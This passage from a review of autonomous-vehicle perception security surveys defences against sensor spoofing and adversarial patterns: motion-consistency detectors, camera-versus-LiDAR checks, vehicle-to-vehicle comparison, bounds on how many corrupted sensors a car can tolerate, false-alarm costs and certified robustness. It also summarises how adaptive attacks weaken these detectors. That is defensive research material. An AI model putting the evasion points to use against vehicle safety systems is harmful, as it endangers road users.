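ADoPT also takes 2.1 seconds to process a scan, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 m. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the original accuracy.

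Most missed attacks involved false points attached to a real object. Cho and colleagues consider these misses harmless because the car has to avoid the real object anyway. Frustum attacks are a counterexample because false points near a real car can change that car's apparent position and speed.

### Object class and motion

An attacker who makes a car look like a pedestrian to a detector doesn't usually make it move like one. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which uses a neural network to infer an object's type from the position and shape of its bounding box over several frames. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the inferred type differs from the detector's label.

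On real driving videos, PercepGuard raised false alarms in up to 5% of cases. It detected more than 99% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knew how it worked could optimise a patch to also change the bounding box, and the detection rate fell to 85.7% against the largest patches.

Man and colleagues then gave the program two more inputs, the car's own speed and the object's relative speed. In a driving simulator, they tested what happened when the attacker could also falsify these inputs:

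| Sensors under attack | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, LiDAR and speed sensor | 72.7% |

The extra data helped a great deal when they were correct. When all three sensors were attacked, detection was worse than with the camera alone on real videos, although the two tests used different data. Attacking all three at once would be difficult on a road because, according to Man and colleagues, an attacker has to get within a few centimetres of the speed sensor.

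They also mounted a monitor on the back of a vehicle and, in other tests, projected patterns onto the vehicle. PercepGuard caught 43 of these 45 attacks. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 other attack sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781. This score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, both would be about 78%.

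PercepGuard checks an object's type, not whether its position is right, so it missed nearly all the cardboard attacks, which shifted a parked car's bounding box but left it looking and moving roughly like a car. Lou and colleagues also retrained the path predictor on examples of this attack, but the collision rate fell only from 40% to 35%.

A later program, *VOGUES*, identifies parts of an object and checks whether they behave consistently with the object's type and track. It detected 96.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. To evade it, an adaptive attacker needed changes 30 times stronger than those used in earlier attacks on trackers.

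### One sensor against another

Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is a partial exception, using camera images to check the car's estimated position and the obstacles it reports.

PhyScout finds distinctive points, such as the corners of a window, in successive images and calculates their positions in 3D. It uses the car's estimated movement to predict where those points will appear in the next image. If the car's estimated position is false, the predicted points will be in the wrong places. PhyScout makes a similar prediction for a reported obstacle, using the obstacle's claimed distance.

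Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout with Apollo in a simulator. PhyScout detected every type of attack they tried within 100 milliseconds, without a graphics processor. In one test, they shifted the car's estimated position sideways by 0.2 m per frame for ten frames. The difference between the predicted and actual image points rose to 132, above the alarm threshold of 40.

The researchers chose the thresholds after comparing normal and attacked runs, and made sure the thresholds covered all the attacks, so the perfect result is weak evidence about attacks they hadn't seen. A much slower shift, like the early stage of FusionRipper, would also produce a smaller difference in each frame.

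The attacks changed Apollo's internal data and left the camera images intact. PhyScout relies on those images, so if an attacker also makes the images match the false data, PhyScout has nothing correct to compare that data with. Khan and Hasan propose such an attack, which puts an infrared image and LiDAR points in the same place.

Comparing several cameras can also miss an attack. *AD²* (2026) trains a program to look for conflicts between cameras with overlapping views and between successive images. This could reveal interference with one camera, but it could miss a poster beside the road, because the poster is a real object that appears consistently in every camera facing it.

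### One vehicle against another

Another vehicle can check the scene from a different position. In a frustum attack, the false points line up with a real car only from the victim's direction. A vehicle at a side road could see that the space where the victim detects a car is empty. Comparing views would help less against a stop sign altered with stickers, because both vehicles might use similar networks and make the same mistake.

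The comparison also requires both vehicles to know their own positions. If the sender's estimate of its position is off by 0.9 m, it will misplace every object it reports by the same amount. A check strict enough to catch small displacements would therefore raise many false alarms.

The messages that vehicles share can also be false. An attacker who controls a participating vehicle can report a nonexistent pedestrian behind a lorry. The receiving car can't check this with its own sensors, and shared data are most useful for such hidden places. A digital signature can prove who sent a message, but not that its content is true. Requiring a majority of vehicles to agree doesn't solve the problem if one attacker can pose as several vehicles.

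If the receiving car can observe the place, it can compare the message with its own measurements. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a check of this kind and acknowledges that it fails if the attacker falsifies both the message and the measurements. The paper suggests using sensors that an attacker can't reach in the same way. It also suggests attestation, in which hardware verifies that nobody has altered a sensor's output. Attestation could stop an attacker from changing data inside the car, but it would accept an image of an altered road because the camera recorded it correctly.

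### How many corrupted sensors a car can tolerate

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, calculated how many corrupted sensors a system can correct. Suppose there are p sensors and each could determine the true state alone. The system can always recover that state if the number of corrupted sensors, q, satisfies

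q < p/2.

Suppose four sensors measure the distance to another car. Two indicate 30 m and two indicate 40 m. The attacker could have corrupted either pair. Both explanations require two corrupted sensors and fit the data equally well, so the true distance cannot be calculated from these measurements.

Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it. *Linear system security* (2017) defines a system's "security index" as the smallest number of sensors an attacker must corrupt to go undetected. In the best case, the index equals the total number of sensors. An attack on half the number of sensors given by the index can prevent correction.

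| Sensors that each suffice alone | Corrupted sensors always detected | Corrupted sensors always corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

A car with two sensors can detect that one is wrong but can't tell which. With a third, it can rely on the two that agree, as long as the attacker has corrupted only one. If the true distance is 30 m and the sensors indicate 30, 40 and 40 m, the car can still detect the conflict, but the two sensors that agree are wrong.

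Fawzi and colleagues also give a condition for sensors that measure different things. Any two possible states of the world must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. A self-driving car may have many sensors and still fail this condition. A camera, a LiDAR and a radar might all show whether something large is ahead, but only the camera can distinguish a 30 km/h sign from a 50 km/h sign. For the speed limit, then, p is 1 and the car can't even detect an error.

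The theorem assumes a linear system without noise and an attacker who always targets the same sensors. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) showed that the same limit applies when the attacker switches between sensors. In a real car, noise also lets small errors pass as ordinary inaccuracy.

The protection weakens further when one attack corrupts several sensors, because the theorem's guarantee depends on the number of corrupted sensors rather than the number of attacks. The altered traffic cone in MSF-ADV corrupted two sensors, and the metal boards that hid a parked car corrupted three. Adding two more cameras wouldn't help much if one sticker deceives them all. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that extra sensors protect against random attacks but not against a deliberate attack on a type of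 sensor that the attacker knows. A more useful measure of protection is therefore the number of separate attacks needed to corrupt a majority of the sensors.

### The cost of false alarms

A car that processes ten frames a second checks 36,000 frames an hour. If one normal frame in 10,000 causes a false alarm, the car will have one about every 17 minutes. ADoPT flagged 4.5% of normal frames, which would mean a false alarm about every two seconds.

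A program could wait for three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If the errors were independent, this would reduce ADoPT's false alarms to about one every 18 minutes. But a bush or fence that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next, so false alarms would be more frequent. Waiting also gives a real attack more time before the alarm.

Because attacks are rare, almost every alarm would be false. If a car encountered one attack in 10,000 hours of driving and had a false alarm every 17 minutes, it would have about 35,000 false alarms for each real attack, even if it detected every attack.

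At 10 frames per second, the program could wrongly flag no more than one frame in 36 million to have only one false alarm in 1,000 hours. If frames are independent, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. Tests on a few hundred or a few thousand recorded frames can't establish such a low rate.

### What a car should do when its sensors disagree

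Stopping is not always safe. Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, and it is often the attacker's goal in an injection attack. If a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker could make it stop by adding noise to one sensor, without having to make the false data consistent.

The car can often slow down while it collects more evidence. Suppose it is travelling at 60 km/h when its camera and LiDAR disagree about an object 60 m ahead. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it takes 2.8 seconds to slow to 40 km/h, which gives it 28 more frames to resolve the conflict. The object is then still 21 m away, and the car can stop within about 10 m by braking at 6 m/s². If the object turns out to be false, the car has lost only a little time.

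This works only if the conflict appears early. At 60 km/h, the car needs 23 m to stop even with hard braking, so if the object is 25 m away, braking must start within about a tenth of a second. Braking is then usually the better choice, because hitting a pedestrian is worse than stopping for a phantom. An attacker can exploit this by creating phantoms at short range, if the equipment allows it.

The best response also depends on what is in doubt. If the car can't trust its satellite position, it can rely on its other sensors for a few seconds, but not for long. Asking the driver to take over helps only if there is a driver who is paying attention.

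### What certified robustness guarantees

Most defences are supported by test results, and a new attack may defeat them. A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee that covers every change within a stated range. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such method for camera-LiDAR fusion.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the image and the point cloud many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy and takes the median result. A small change to the input hardly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't move the median far.

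Suppose the detector's median confidence for a car is the quantity to protect. If a change alters the image by at most M₁ and the point cloud by at most M₂, and the added noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the new median can't be lower than the original result at the percentile

Φ(−√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root equals 0.5, this is the 31st percentile. The guarantee holds if the detector's confidence at that percentile is still above the detection threshold.

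Turning a car by 30° changes far too many pixels for this formula to be useful on its own. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the rotation into steps of 0.1° and tested 1,000 noisy copies for each step. They assumed that the sensor data change smoothly within a step, which they checked by experiment but did not prove.

Tests in a driving simulator rotated the car ahead by up to 30° in either direction or varied its distance between 10 and 15 m. The table shows the share of scenes in which the system was guaranteed to detect the car with at least 80% confidence, or to draw a box that overlapped the true one by at least 50%.

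| Detector | Sensors | Turned: detection | Turned: box | Moved: detection | Moved: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion is more robust than a single sensor, but how robust it is depends on the design. CLOCs was the only system with any guarantee for the position of the bounding box. FocalsConv had a perfect result for detecting a turned car but no guarantee for detecting a moved one.

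A guarantee of 0% doesn't mean the detector always fails, because the guarantee may be too low. For turned cars, CLOCs was guaranteed to place the box correctly in 53% of scenes, but it did so in 98% when the researchers searched for the worst angle.

COMMIT's guarantees apply only when the car ahead really turns or moves and both sensors record the change correctly. They show that a detector will recognise certain real scenes, but not that it will reject false ones. They also don't cover stickers, spoofed laser points or an object shaped to evade both sensors.

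### Rules and incident records

In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, carmakers must manage cybersecurity risks to get a new type of vehicle approved. They have to assess threats, reduce the risks, monitor for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. The regulation's original list of threats includes false satellite signals, one sender posing as many vehicles, and tampering with the information a sensor collects. The list doesn't include altered signs or road surfaces, and the regulation sets no minimum rate for detecting attacks.

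The ISO/SAE 21434 standard describes how to manage a vehicle's cybersecurity from design to disposal. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* notes that the standard treats sensor integrity as part of this work but doesn't specify technical measures for detecting attacks.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as glare that prevents a camera from detecting a pedestrian, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. If an ordinary road repair misleads the lane detector, the problem falls under the standard, but if someone paints the same pattern to mislead the car, it is a security matter. The car's sensors would record the same thing in both cases, so a defence against one could also help against the other.

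A search found no confirmed case of sensor spoofing or an adversarial pattern being used against a deployed self-driving car outside research. The closest cases involve simple obstruction. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The taxis stopped as a precaution, so the activists didn't need to deceive several sensors consistently.

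The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this total doesn't show whether any involved an attack. Investigators may also have trouble recognising an attack, because if the false data passed every check, the car's logs could look like those of a normal drive. Only outside evidence, such as a witness or another vehicle's recording, would then reveal the attack.
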